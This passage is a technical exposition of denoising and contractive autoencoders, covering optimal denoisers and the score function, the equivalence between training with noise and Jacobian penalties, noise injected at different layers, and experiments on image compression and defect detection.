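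This argument holds for any kind of noise. For example, with masking noise, the best output for a missing pixel is its average value over all the images that agree with the visible pixels. The argument also holds for the cross-entropy loss, which Vincent and colleagues used on digits, because the mean minimises that loss too.

Suppose a clean pixel is either 0 or 1 with equal probability, the noise is Gaussian with $\sigma = 0.3$, and the noisy value is 0.6. The density of that noisy value is proportional to $e^{-0.6^2/0.18} \approx 0.135$ if the clean value is 0 and $e^{-0.4^2/0.18} \approx 0.411$ if it is 1. The probability that the clean value is 1 is therefore $0.411/0.546 \approx 0.75$, which is also the best output.

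If a clean pixel is either 0 or 1, and the noisy input leaves a 75% chance that it was 1, a network trained with squared error learns to output the average, 0.75, a grey that no clean pixel has. Outputting 1 would be exactly right more often, but its expected squared error is 0.25, compared with 0.19 for the grey. This is why these networks tend to produce blurry pictures when there is a lot of noise. In a real image, the neighbouring pixels usually make one value much more likely, which pushes the average close to 0 or 1.

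### Why denoising moves an input towards probable data

With Gaussian noise, there is a second way to describe the same average. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, proved that the optimal reconstruction under squared error satisfies

$$r^*(\tilde{x}) \approx \tilde{x} + \sigma^2\, \nabla \log p(\tilde{x}),$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is whatever the network receives and $p$ is the probability density of clean data. As $\sigma$ goes to 0, the gap between the two sides shrinks faster than $\sigma^2$. The gradient $\nabla \log p$ is the score, which points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. So for small noise, the ideal network returns its input plus a small step towards more probable data.

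A noisy point usually has more clean data on one side than on the other. If an input lies just off the surface where digits concentrate, most of the clean images that could have produced it are on the surface. Their average is also on or near the surface, so moving the input towards that average moves it towards the surface.

A short calculation makes this precise. Adding noise to the data blurs its density $p$ into a smoother density $p_\sigma$:

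$$p_\sigma(\tilde{x}) = \int p(x)\,\varphi_\sigma(\tilde{x} - x)\,dx,$$

where $\varphi_\sigma$ is the Gaussian density of the noise. Differentiating $\varphi_\sigma$ with respect to $\tilde{x}$ multiplies it by $(x - \tilde{x})/\sigma^2$. Dividing the result by $p_\sigma(\tilde{x})$ turns the integral into an average over the possible clean inputs, which gives

$$\frac{\partial \log p_\sigma(\tilde{x})}{\partial \tilde{x}} = \frac{r^*(\tilde{x}) - \tilde{x}}{\sigma^2}.$$

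This formula holds at every noise level, but it involves the score of the blurred density. As $\sigma$ approaches zero, the blur disappears and the formula becomes the one in Alain and Bengio's theorem.

The theorem assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent any function. To test an actual network, Alain and Bengio trained one with 1,000 hidden units on 10,000 points along a spiral in the plane, with $\sigma = 0.01$, and drew an arrow from each input to its reconstruction. Near the spiral, the arrows pointed to the closest arm, and on the arm they had almost no length. However, they had trained the network several times and picked two of the best-looking results, and they also show a run in which the arrows were wrong far from the spiral. The experiment shows that a network can learn the score near the data, but not that it always does.

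The arrows also shrank to zero halfway between two arms, where they switch from pointing at one arm to pointing at the other. An input there is unlike any of the training data, but the autoencoder returns it almost unchanged. A small reconstruction error therefore does not guarantee that an input is probable, which matters to anyone who uses that error to flag unusual inputs.

Choosing the training noise level involves a trade-off. In another experiment, Alain and Bengio placed data along a curve in ten dimensions and found that $\sigma = 0.1$ worked well. With much more noise, the network learned a blurred version of the density, while with much less, it had no training examples away from the curve, so its behaviour there was unpredictable.

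Diffusion models, which generate images by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step, use the same objective. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (Mignacco and Mori, 2025) describes how these models train a network to denoise inputs at a succession of noise levels. The network's correction at each level, divided by $\sigma^2$, estimates the score of the data blurred by that much noise, and the generator follows these estimates towards probable images. Pascal Vincent made the connection to autoencoders in a 2011 paper, which showed that minimising the denoising error is equivalent to fitting the score of the blurred density.

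### The linear case

If the data are Gaussian, the optimal denoiser is linear and one can calculate everything by hand. Take a single direction in which the clean data have mean 0 and variance $v$. A linear network multiplies the noisy value by some factor $a$. Its expected squared error has one part from shrinking the signal and one from letting noise through:

$$(1 - a)^2 v + a^2 \sigma^2.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives

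$$a = \frac{v}{v + \sigma^2}, \qquad \text{with a remaining error of } \frac{v\sigma^2}{v + \sigma^2}.$$

Directions with a lot of signal pass through almost unchanged, while directions that are mostly noise shrink to almost nothing.

Suppose the data have two directions, with variances 4 and 0.01, and the noise variance is $\sigma^2 = 0.25$. The optimal denoiser scales these directions by $4/4.25 \approx 0.94$ and $0.01/0.26 \approx 0.04$. Its mean squared errors are about 0.235 and 0.010, or 0.245 in total, while copying the input would leave an error of 0.25 in each direction, or 0.50 in total. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the low-variance direction, where there was hardly any signal to lose. The denoiser also shrinks clean inputs, which gives an error of about 0.023 on them, whereas copying would give none.

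Alain and Bengio's approximation holds only when the noise is small compared with the spread of the data in every direction, and data close to a thin surface have very little spread across it. The score of a Gaussian with variance $v$ is $-x/v$, so their formula gives a factor of $1 - \sigma^2/v$. In the same example, this is 0.9375 in the high-variance direction, very close to the true 0.941, but $1 - 25 = -24$ in the other direction, which is clearly wrong. The exact version, which uses the blurred density, gives the right factor in both directions.

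### How the shrinkage develops during training

Pretorius, Kroon and Kamper (2018), in *Learning Dynamics of Linear Denoising Autoencoders*, worked out how a linear network arrives at these factors. In each direction of the data, the network multiplies by an encoder weight $w_1$ and then by a decoder weight $w_2$, so the overall factor is $w = w_2 w_1$. Averaged over the noise, training minimises

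$$\frac{\lambda}{2}(1 - w_2 w_1)^2 + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}(w_2 w_1)^2,$$

up to a constant, where $\lambda$ is the variance of the data in that direction multiplied by the number of training examples, and $\varepsilon$ is the noise variance multiplied by the same number. The factor settles at $\lambda/(\lambda + \varepsilon)$, which equals $v/(v + \sigma^2)$. In simulations with $\lambda = 1$, it settled at 1 without noise, at 1/2 with $\varepsilon = 1$ and at 1/6 with $\varepsilon = 5$. The network learns high-variance directions first. Without noise, it would eventually learn to reproduce the low-variance ones too, but with a suitable amount of noise it largely ignores them.

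The result resembles that of weight decay, which penalises the squared size of the weights. Pretorius and colleagues show that in any one direction a weight-decay penalty of $\gamma = \lambda\varepsilon/(\lambda + \varepsilon)$ gives the same factor as the noise. Because $\gamma$ depends on $\lambda$, no single penalty can match the noise in all directions at once. In the units of the two-direction example, the matching penalties would be 0.235 for the high-variance direction and 0.0096 for the other.

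A single penalty of $\gamma = 0.235$ would do little harm in the low-variance direction, since it would remove that direction completely. It would do much more harm in a direction where $v = 0.25$, equal to the noise variance. Weight decay multiplies the input by $1 - \gamma/v$, or by zero if $\gamma$ exceeds $v$, so it would keep only 6% of the input in that direction, while the optimal denoiser would keep half.

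Noise also slows training less than weight decay does. At the start, when both weights are close to zero, the noise term in the update contains a product of three small numbers and has practically no effect, so the weights grow at a rate set by $\lambda$, as they would without noise. Weight decay acts from the first step and cuts the growth rate to $\lambda - \gamma$, so the network takes longer to learn each direction. With a weak penalty, such as $\gamma = 0.09$ at $\lambda = 1$, the delay is barely noticeable.

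Pretorius and colleagues checked these predictions on linear networks trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and found good agreement. They also trained nonlinear networks on both datasets. The denoising network learned as fast as an ordinary autoencoder, measured in passes through the data, while the one with weight decay learned more slowly. The nonlinear results are only a rough confirmation, because the team trained each network once and compared the curves by eye.

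Noise and weight decay have similar effects on linear networks, but they lead nonlinear networks to learn different features. Vincent and colleagues trained one-layer autoencoders with 200 hidden units on 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. With Gaussian noise of $\sigma = 0.5$, the encoder's weights became detectors for edges at various angles. With weight decay instead of noise, the weights formed at most blurry local spots across the ten penalty strengths tested. A linear network can only scale the directions of the data up or down, so noise and weight decay can differ only in how much they scale each direction. A nonlinear network can respond to different features in different inputs, which leaves room for larger differences.

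### Theory for nonlinear networks

Exact results for nonlinear denoising autoencoders exist mainly for small networks on simplified data. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Denoising Autoencoders* (Cui and Zdeborová, 2023) derives a formula for the test error of a two-layer nonlinear network when the data form several Gaussian clouds. The network has a skip connection, which adds a scaled copy of the input directly to the output. Without this connection, the network behaves much like principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions of greatest variance.

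Mignacco and Mori used the same design to study how the network changes during training. Their input is $\tilde{x} = \sqrt{1-\Delta}\,x + \sqrt{\Delta}\,\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise of variance 1 and $\Delta$ sets the noise level. If the data in each cloud have variance $s^2$ in every direction, the best scale for the skip connection is, to leading order,

$$b^* = \frac{\sqrt{1-\Delta}\,s^2}{(1-\Delta)s^2 + \Delta}.$$

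This is the linear shrinkage factor again. The signal variance in the input is $(1-\Delta)s^2$, the noise variance is $\Delta$, and dividing by $\sqrt{1-\Delta}$ undoes the scaling of the input. With $s = 0.1$ and $\Delta = 0.25$, the skip connection passes on only about 3% of the input. The few hidden units learn the centres of the clouds, so the network pulls each noisy point most of the way to the centre of its cloud.

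Mignacco and Mori then asked whether a network should train at the noise level at which it will be tested. For a linear version of the model, they calculated the noise schedule that gives the lowest final error. Varying the noise gave a reduction in error 10–30% larger than constant noise did. On MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1, the improvement reached 40%. The best schedule depended on the data, usually lowering the noise first and raising it later for the simulated clouds, but doing the opposite for the digits.

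*A solvable model of learning generative diffusion*, by Cui, Pehlevan and Lu, extends this kind of analysis to a diffusion model built from a two-layer autoencoder. For data on a curved surface, *A Geometric Understanding of Denoising Autoencoder with Applications to Image Denoising* (2026) gives an upper bound on the error of a nonlinear network trained on a limited number of examples. However, in *Beyond Linear and Overcomplete Regimes* (2026), Das, Esser and colleagues describe the theory of autoencoders in general as largely confined to linear models or networks without a narrow code. They derive equations for how a nonlinear autoencoder with a narrow code changes during training.

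### What the theory leaves open about the code

Almost all of these results concern the reconstruction. The optimal denoiser is a single function from noisy inputs to outputs, and many combinations of encoder and decoder can produce it. Alain and Bengio stress that training with small noise limits the sensitivity of the whole reconstruction, not that of the encoder alone.

In the two-direction example, the encoder could multiply the two values by 0.94 and 0.04, and the decoder could pass the code through unchanged. Or the encoder could copy both values, and the decoder could shrink them. Both networks are optimal denoisers with an error of 0.245, but in the second, noise moves the code exactly as far as it moves the input. The displacement $S$, measured relative to the distance between typical clean codes, is about 0.18 for the first network and 0.25 for the second.

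After each code number is divided by its standard deviation to remove the effect of scale, noise moves both codes by about 2.5 times the typical distance between two clean codes. The low-variance number is nearly all noise, and multiplying it by 0.04 shrinks the signal and the noise together. The reconstruction hardly suffers because the network shrinks that number before it reaches the output. This shrinking does not protect a classifier trained on standardised codes.

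A skip connection, which bypasses the code, makes the reconstruction depend even less on the code. In Mignacco and Mori's model, the largest part of the denoising error depends only on the skip connection. A network like this could therefore remove noise well and still have a poor code.

A low reconstruction error also does not guarantee that the code holds the useful information. Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026), in *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*, constructed data with two hidden factors. The second depends on the first but is uncorrelated with it. For example, it might tend to be positive whenever the first is far from zero in either direction. They scaled the data so that the second factor adds no extra variance in its direction. A linear autoencoder misses this factor entirely, whereas a nonlinear one with a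 single hidden unit can find both, even though it has a higher reconstruction error on new data than the linear one. These autoencoders were trained without added noise, but a linear denoiser would also miss the second factor, since its shrinkage factors depend only on variances.

The early experiments do not settle whether the codes resist noise either. Vincent and colleagues set out to make codes that stay almost the same when the input is damaged, but they judged the codes by classification error and by the features the encoders learned, not by how far noise moved the codes. Their linear classifiers show that the codes contained useful information about the digits, but codes can contain such information and still be sensitive to noise.

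## Is adding noise the same as penalising sensitivity?

For a linear autoencoder, adding noise to the input is equivalent to penalising sensitivity. In a direction where the clean data have variance $v$, a linear network that multiplies its input by $a$ has an expected denoising error of $(1-a)^2 v + a^2\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The first term is the error on clean inputs, and the second is a penalty of $\sigma^2$ times the squared derivative of the reconstruction, which is $a$. This equivalence holds for noise of any size. In a nonlinear network it is only approximate, and it requires small noise and an accurate reconstruction.

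### Expanding the denoising loss

Let $x$ be a clean input and $\varepsilon$ be Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on each pixel. Let $J_r$ be the Jacobian of the whole reconstruction map $r$. For a 28 by 28 image, it has 784 rows and 784 columns. The encoder Jacobian $J$ covers only the map from the input to the code.

The derivation starts with a second-order Taylor expansion of each output pixel around the clean input:

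$$r_k(x+\varepsilon) \approx r_k(x) + \sum_j \frac{\partial r_k}{\partial x_j}\varepsilon_j + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial^2 r_k}{\partial x_i \partial x_j}\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j.$$

Let $e_k = r_k(x) - x_k$ be the residual, which is the error at pixel $k$ when the input is clean. Subtracting $x_k$, squaring, and keeping everything up to second order in the noise gives

$$e_k^2 + 2e_k\sum_j \frac{\partial r_k}{\partial x_j}\varepsilon_j + \Big(\sum_j \frac{\partial r_k}{\partial x_j}\varepsilon_j\Big)^2 + e_k\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial^2 r_k}{\partial x_i\partial x_j}\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j.$$

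Now average over the noise. Each $\varepsilon_j$ averages to 0, so the part that is linear in the noise disappears. The product $\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j$ averages to 0 when $i \neq j$ and to $\sigma^2$ when $i = j$. Adding up the output pixels gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|r(x+\varepsilon)-x\|^2 = \|r(x)-x\|^2 + \sigma^2\|J_r\|_F^2 + \sigma^2\sum_k e_k\,\Delta r_k + O(\sigma^4),$$

where $\Delta r_k = \sum_j \partial^2 r_k/\partial x_j^2$ measures how much output $k$ curves. Third-order terms average to zero because the noise is symmetric, so the remaining error shrinks as $\sigma^4$.

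The Jacobian penalty, $\sigma^2\|J_r\|_F^2$, is the average squared distance that small noise moves the output. The curvature term, $\sigma^2\sum_k e_k\Delta r_k$, arises because noise shifts the average output of a curved function. If an output bends upwards, its average over noisy inputs is higher than its value at the clean input. This shift reduces the error if the output was too low and increases it if the output was too high, so the curvature term can have either sign.

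### Bishop's equivalence

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, derived this kind of expansion for any network trained with squared error, though he credits an earlier paper by Webb with the formula containing both terms. Tikhonov regularisation adds a penalty on the squared derivatives of the fitted function. The curvature term is not such a penalty. It has no lower bound, so minimising the expanded loss directly could push the term down without limit.

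Bishop's contribution was an argument for dropping it. With squared error, the best network outputs the average target for each input, so its residual averages to zero. Small noise shifts the best network by an amount of order $\sigma^2$, which makes the curvature term of order $\sigma^4$ at the minimum. Individual residuals can still be large, as long as they average out over the targets. Bishop concluded that training with noise and training with the Jacobian penalty lead to the same network when the noise is small. (The printed formula has an extra factor of ½ on the curvature term, which doesn't affect the argument.)

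There is a gap in this argument, because a term can be zero at the minimum and still move the minimum if its slope there is not zero. Take one input dimension, and let $m(x)$ be the average target and $p$ the data density. Solving both problems to order $\sigma^2$ gives

$$m + \sigma^2\big[m'(\log p)' + \tfrac{1}{2}m''\big] \quad \text{with noise, and} \quad m + \sigma^2\big[m'(\log p)' + m''\big] \quad \text{with the penalty.}$$

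Adding noise and penalising sensitivity give different solutions whenever the function to be learned, $m(x)$, is curved, and the difference is as large as the effect of the penalty. In an autoencoder the target is the input, so $m(x) = x$ and $m'' = 0$. Both solutions then become $x + \sigma^2(\log p)'$, the small-noise formula for the ideal denoiser.

Bishop also analysed the cross-entropy loss, which many autoencoders use on digit images. The penalty then weights each squared derivative by $1/(y(1-y))$, where $y$ is the output value. The weight is 4 for a mid-grey output and about 101 for an output of 0.01. Noise therefore discourages sensitivity most at pixels that the network reconstructs as nearly black or nearly white.

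### The reconstruction contractive autoencoder

Alain and Bengio stated the result for autoencoders as their Proposition 1. If the optimal reconstruction approaches $x$ as $\sigma$ goes to 0, the denoising loss equals

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|r(x)-x\|^2 + \sigma^2\|J_r(x)\|_F^2\big]$$

plus an error that shrinks faster than $\sigma^2$. They called an autoencoder trained on this loss, with clean inputs and an explicit penalty, a reconstruction contractive autoencoder. They also proved that its optimal reconstruction is $x + \sigma^2\nabla\log p(x)$ to the same accuracy, so it learns the score just as a denoising autoencoder does.

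To check this, Alain and Bengio computed both optimal solutions numerically for a one-dimensional density at noise levels of 1.00, 0.31, 0.16 and 0.06, treating the output at each of 1,000 grid points as a free number. The two estimates of the score were close to each other and approached the true score as the noise shrank. This confirms the theorem for a network with unlimited capacity, but it doesn't test whether ordinary training finds those solutions.

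The ordinary contractive autoencoder penalises only the encoder Jacobian, a distinction that Rifai and colleagues had already drawn in 2011.

Training with noise takes much less computation than evaluating the explicit penalty on $J_r$. For a 784-pixel image, $J_r$ has 614,656 entries, whereas a denoising step needs only one random perturbation and one ordinary pass through the network. However, the estimate of the penalty at each step is noisier.

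### When the curvature term stays

The curvature term is negligible if the network reproduces its clean training inputs almost exactly, which is the condition *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) gives. The term is also zero wherever the network is locally linear. A network of rectified linear units, which output either their input or zero, is linear within each of many small regions. Noise can still move an input across a boundary between regions, where the slope changes abruptly.

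Neither condition is guaranteed. An autoencoder with a 32-number code generally cannot reproduce every image, even when it trains on very little noise, so its residual remains and the curvature term may too. Proposition 1 excludes this case by assuming that the reconstruction approaches $x$. Residuals are also large early in training. *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech* (2026), which adds realistic noise to brain recordings used to decode speech, notes that the penalty therefore describes training better as the network converges.

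The same paper covers noise that is correlated or stronger in some directions. If the noise has covariance $\Sigma$, the squared-error penalty becomes $\mathrm{tr}(J_r\Sigma J_r^\top)$, which suppresses sensitivity mainly in the directions where the noise is strong. A plain Frobenius penalty would not reproduce this effect.

### Large noise

A network's derivatives at a clean input are of little use for predicting its behaviour far from that input. For the earlier pixel, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and noise of $\sigma = 0.3$, the ideal denoiser is an S-shaped curve. At a clean input of 0, its output is about 0.004 and its slope about 0.04, but halfway between 0 and 1 its slope is about 2.8. Noise often moves the input into that steep part. The sum of the clean error, the Jacobian penalty and the curvature term at the clean inputs predicts a mean squared error of 0.0003, but the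 true value is about 0.036, roughly a hundred times larger.

There is some experimental evidence of the same limit. *Conditioning noise is a free regularizer for LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) adds noise to the signal that steers an image generator while fine-tuning it on microscope images of tissue. The penalty should grow with the square of the noise scale, so an eightfold increase in scale should raise it 64-fold, but the measured benefit was flat over that range. That network is not an autoencoder, but the expansion is the same.

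Noise that is large at each unit can still have a small effect on the next layer. Dropout, which randomly sets hidden units to zero during training, changes individual units drastically, but the next layer adds up many units and the disturbances partly cancel. In *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout* (2020), the quadratic term of the expansion accounted for more than 80% of the change in loss for a language model trained with half its hidden units dropped.

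### Masking and salt-and-pepper noise

Masking has no small-noise limit, because masking fewer pixels makes the corruption rarer but still sets each masked pixel to 0. Even when the masked fraction $\nu$ is tiny, the change in loss depends on how the output responds to deleting a whole pixel, which a derivative need not predict.

Masking also shifts the average input, because it only ever darkens pixels. The average masked image is $(1-\nu)x$, a dimmed copy of the original, so the expansion has to start there. *From Linearity to Non-Linearity* (2025) does this for masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden patches of an image. For independently masked pixels, the first-order result is

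$$\|x - r((1-\nu)x)\|^2 + \nu(1-\nu)\sum_j x_j^2\,\Big\|\frac{\partial r}{\partial x_j}\Big\|^2,$$

with the derivatives taken at the dimmed image. This is a sensitivity penalty of a kind, but it weights each pixel by its squared brightness, so black pixels contribute nothing. Masking 20% and masking 80% of the pixels give the same coefficient, 0.16, but the network has to rebuild the image from a copy at 80% brightness in one case and 20% in the other. A first-order formula is also least reliable here, since at $\nu = 0.8$ every white pixel that survives lies 0.8 away from its average.

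Salt-and-pepper noise also shifts the average. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) expands the loss for this kind of noise and finds a curvature term and a term proportional to the gradient of the loss. The gradient term would cancel for Gaussian noise. Alain and Bengio left masking and salt-and-pepper noise as open problems for their theory, and described the reliance on vanishing noise as "troubling".

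### Noise at different layers

Noise can also enter inside the network. Poole and colleagues worked out in 2014 which penalty results from each position, for a one-layer sigmoid encoder and a linear decoder. Let $w_i$ be the weights of code unit $i$, which the decoder reuses, and $s_i'$ the slope of its sigmoid at the current input. For Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the penalties are:

| Where the noise enters | Penalty | What it reduces |
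|---|---|---|
| Input pixels | $\sigma^2\sum_{i,l} s_i' s_l' (w_i\cdot w_l)^2$ | Sensitivity of the reconstruction |
| Just before the sigmoid | $\sigma^2\sum_i (s_i')^2\lVert w_i\rVert^2$ | Sensitivity of the encoder |
| The code, after the sigmoid | $\sigma^2\sum_i \lVert w_i\rVert^2$ | Size of the decoder weights |

The penalty for noise on the code is exact because the decoder is linear. The penalties for noise on the input and just before the sigmoid are approximations that hold for small noise. Poole and colleagues print $\sigma^4$ in the formula for input noise, where the expansion gives $\sigma^2$. The input penalty contains the overlaps $w_i\cdot w_l$ between the weights of different units, so it encourages the units to respond to different features. Noise just before the sigmoid gives the same penalty as the contractive autoencoder.

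The penalty depends on the kind of noise added to the code. If the variance is proportional to a unit's activation $h_i$, the penalty is proportional to $\sum_i h_i\|w_i\|^2$, which pushes most activations towards zero, as in a sparse autoencoder. Dropout with probability $p$ gives the penalty $p(1-p)\sum_i h_i^2\|w_i\|^2$.

Poole and colleagues compared a denoising autoencoder with one that also had dropout on the code, using 12-by-12 patches of natural images. At the noise level used in training, the average reconstruction error was 3.2 without dropout and 2.5 with it. On MNIST, after ordinary fine-tuning, a denoising autoencoder with 2,000 hidden units misclassified 145 of the 10,000 test digits, a contractive one 149, and a denoising one with dropout 138, but chance alone could produce these differences. Adding Gaussian noise to the code instead gave 159 errors, close to the 164 of an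 autoencoder without any noise, which fits the prediction that such noise acts only as weight decay.

### Noise as a regulariser for image compression

Zou and colleagues applied the expansion to their noise-trained image compressors. Training already added random noise to the code to imitate rounding, so the only change was to add Gaussian noise to the encoder's input. The target was still the clean image.

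A compressor's training loss has two parts, the number of bits needed to store the code and the reconstruction error. Input noise affects both. The reconstruction error gains the Jacobian penalty and the curvature term from the expansion above. The bit count gains a penalty on the encoder, which in the simplest case is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i \frac{\|J_i\|^2}{s_i^2},$$

where $J_i$ is row $i$ of the encoder Jacobian and $s_i$ is the standard deviation that the compressor predicts for code number $i$. Code numbers that it predicts precisely carry the heaviest penalty. An ordinary denoising autoencoder has no such term, because its loss puts no price on the code. There is also a second curvature term on the bit count, which Zou and colleagues expect to average out near zero.

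The curvature term in the reconstruction error remains because a compressor never reproduces an image exactly at a finite file size. Zou and colleagues expect this term to be largest for small files. They therefore anneal the noise during training, lowering its level exponentially from $\sigma_0$ to about 1% of $\sigma_0$ and then to zero, so the last stage trains on clean images. Each batch uses a random fraction of the current level.

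They tested the method on ELIC, a compressor with a separate model for each quality setting, and on DMCI, a still-image compressor that comes from a video system and uses one model for many settings. The figures below are average savings in file size at equal PSNR across three sets of photographs.

| Compressor | Saving from noisy training |
|---|---|
| ELIC | 2.60% |
| DMCI, base size | 0.85% |
| DMCI, medium | 1.05% |
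| DMCI, large | 2.38% |

The gains are small but consistent. All eight base-size runs with $\sigma_0$ between 0.4 and 0.8 beat the clean-trained model, though all were compared with the same baseline. On a third compressor, HPCM-Large, files shrank by 3.7% to 4.6%, but PSNR also fell by 0.07 to 0.12 dB, so some of the saving came from lower quality.

On one set of photographs, adding noise helped only at starting levels too large for the small-noise formula to be a good guide. With pixels running from 0 to 1, the base model saved nothing at $\sigma_0 = 0.125$, 0.16% at 0.25, 0.90% at 0.5 and 0.86% at 0.75.

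The measured sensitivity agrees with the formula's predictions. The drops already described, about 12% for the encoder and 8% from end to end, came from the base DMCI model and persisted even though training ended on clean images. On the large model, Zou and colleagues computed exact derivatives and found that the encoder's response shrank 8 to 18 percentage points more, depending on the quality setting, when they weighted it by the bits needed to store each code number. But they did not train a compressor with the explicit penalty instead of noise, so it remains uncertain whether lower sensitivity caused the smaller files.

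The study measured these savings on clean photographs and did not compress noisy ones. It shows that training noise can improve ordinary compression, but not whether the compressors handle noisy photographs any better.

### Anchoring the Jacobian to the identity

A penalty on $\|J_r\|_F^2$ pulls every derivative towards zero, including those that carry real detail. In the linear case, if a fine texture has variance 0.01 and the training noise has $\sigma = 0.1$, the optimal network halves the texture even in a clean image, which blurs the image.

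Bauer and Müller (2025), in *Noise & Pattern*, avoid this by adding the same noise to the input and the target. The network then has to turn $\hat{x} + \varepsilon$ into $x + \varepsilon$, where $\hat{x}$ is a damaged version of the clean image $x$. To first order its error is $r(\hat{x}) - x + (J_r - I)\varepsilon$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, so the penalty becomes

$$\sigma^2\|J_r - I\|_F^2.$$

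This pulls the network towards passing small changes through unaltered. The curvature term remains, and it vanishes under the same conditions as before.

Adding the same noise to the input and the target would not teach a network to denoise. In the linear case the loss is $(1-a)^2(v+\sigma^2)$, which is smallest at $a = 1$, where the network copies its input. Bauer and Müller instead want to find defects in manufactured objects. They paste artificial defects of varying shape, texture and opacity into pictures of defect-free objects and train the autoencoder to repair them. At test time, places where the output differs from the input are likely to be defects. Blurring would also create differences in defect-free areas, so the network should repair defects and copy everything else.

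The test used MVTec AD, a benchmark of 5,354 images covering 15 kinds of object and surface. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance, in per cent, that a random defective example ranks above a random defect-free one. Guessing would score 50. The method scored 99.9 for whole images and 99.4 for individual pixels. The best earlier method listed, GLASS, scored 99.9 and 99.3.

Most of that performance comes from the artificial defects. Removing the Gaussian noise lowered the pixel score in all 15 categories, but by only 0.01 to 1.45 points. The largest gap was for metal nuts, where the scores also varied a lot between runs (99.00 ± 0.56 with noise and 97.55 ± 1.13 without). The reconstructions shown in the paper are visibly sharper with noise. However, the paper compares adding noise to both inputs and targets with adding none. Without a third network trained on noisy inputs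 and clean targets, the results cannot show how much of the gain comes from anchoring the Jacobian to the identity instead of to zero.

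## What does penalising the encoder's sensitivity achieve?

Training with noise limits the sensitivity of the whole reconstruction, so an autoencoder can let noise into its code and leave the decoder to remove it. A contractive autoencoder avoids this by penalising the encoder itself. Rifai, Vincent and colleagues (2011), in *Contractive Auto-Encoders*, trained it on the loss

$$\sum_x \Big(L(x, g(f(x))) + \lambda\,\|J(x)\|_F^2\Big),$$

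where $L$ is the reconstruction error on a clean input, $J$ is the encoder Jacobian and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The training involves no noise at all.

### The penalty for a sigmoid layer

If the encoder is a single sigmoid layer, the penalty has a simple formula. Code unit $i$ has the value $h_i = s(\sum_j W_{ij}x_j + b_i)$, and the slope of a sigmoid at the output value $h_i$ is $h_i(1-h_i)$. The derivative of $h_i$ with respect to pixel $j$ is therefore $h_i(1-h_i)W_{ij}$. Squaring and adding up gives

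$$\|J(x)\|_F^2 = \sum_i \big(h_i(1-h_i)\big)^2 \sum_j W_{ij}^2.$$

Training can reduce this sum by shrinking the weights or by pushing the units towards 0 or 1, where the sigmoid is nearly flat. A unit contributes 0.0625 times the sum of its squared weights when its activation is 0.5, but only 0.0023 times that sum when its activation is 0.05. A linear encoder has no flat part, so its penalty is the same as weight decay. Rifai and colleagues point out that a sparse autoencoder is probably contractive without any explicit penalty, because most of its units are near 0.

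The penalty applies only at the training images. A unit that is flat at every training image can still be steep between them, and noise that moves an input into the steep region will change the code a lot.

### What the reconstruction loss preserves

On its own, the penalty would produce an encoder that gives every image the same code. The reconstruction loss prevents this, because the decoder needs different codes to rebuild different images. *A Generative Process for Sampling Contractive Auto-Encoders* (Rifai, Bengio and colleagues, 2012) describes the result as a trade-off. The penalty discourages sensitivity equally in all input directions, but the encoder has to stay sensitive in directions that lead from one likely image to another, such as from a 7 to a slightly more slanted 7.

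The linear case shows how this works. Suppose the encoder multiplies one direction of the data by $w$, and the decoder multiplies it by the same $w$. If the clean data have variance $v$ in that direction, the expected loss is

$$(1-w^2)^2 v + \lambda w^2.$$

This is smallest at $w^2 = 1 - \lambda/(2v)$, or at $w = 0$ if $v$ is below $\lambda/2$. In the earlier example, where the data has variances 4 and 0.01, an encoder with $\lambda = 0.1$ multiplies the high-variance direction by 0.99 and drops the low-variance one.

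Dropping the low-variance number makes the code more robust. With noise of $\sigma = 0.5$, the relative displacement of the standardised code was about 2.5 when the denoiser kept that number and 0.18 when it did not.

However, the penalty distinguishes directions only by their variance. If two classes differed only along the low-variance direction, the contractive encoder would lose that difference. If the training images contained high-variance noise, the encoder would preserve it.

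### Why penalise only the encoder?

Rifai and colleagues wanted codes for a classifier, which discards the decoder, so they cared about the stability of the code rather than the reconstruction. The Jacobian of the reconstruction is the decoder's Jacobian times the encoder's, so training could reduce a penalty on it by making only the decoder less sensitive, which would not help the classifier. They also argue that shrinking the decoder's derivatives could make the reconstruction error harder to reduce, because the error's gradient reaches the encoder's weights through those derivatives.

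If only the encoder is penalised and the decoder has its own weights, the encoder can lower the penalty by shrinking the code, and the decoder can scale it back up. Rifai and colleagues tied the decoder's weights to the encoder's to prevent this.

Zou and colleagues derived an encoder penalty for image compressors that avoids the problem without tying the weights, because rescaling the code and its predicted spread together leaves the penalty unchanged. The noise level sets the penalty's strength, so it needs no separate $\lambda$.

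Yu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Reconstruction of Hidden Representation for Robust Feature Extraction*, object that minimising the Jacobian norm can end in a much worse local optimum. They prove that, for a network that reconstructs well, the squared reconstruction error is at least

$$\frac{\|f(r(x)) - f(x)\|^2}{\|J(x)\|_F^2}.$$

The inequality alone does not show that contraction harms the reconstruction. A smaller Jacobian would raise this lower bound if the numerator stayed fixed, but it also brings the codes of $x$ and $r(x)$ closer together, which reduces the numerator.

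### The 2011 experiments

Rifai and colleagues compared six ways to train a layer of 1,000 code units without labels. One was a restricted Boltzmann machine, the probability model used to build deep belief networks, and the others were autoencoders with tied weights. The team then added an output layer and fine-tuned the whole network with labels. They chose settings such as $\lambda$ by the classification error on held-out images after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, they measured the Jacobian norm and the share of saturated units, those with activations below 0.05 or above 0.95.

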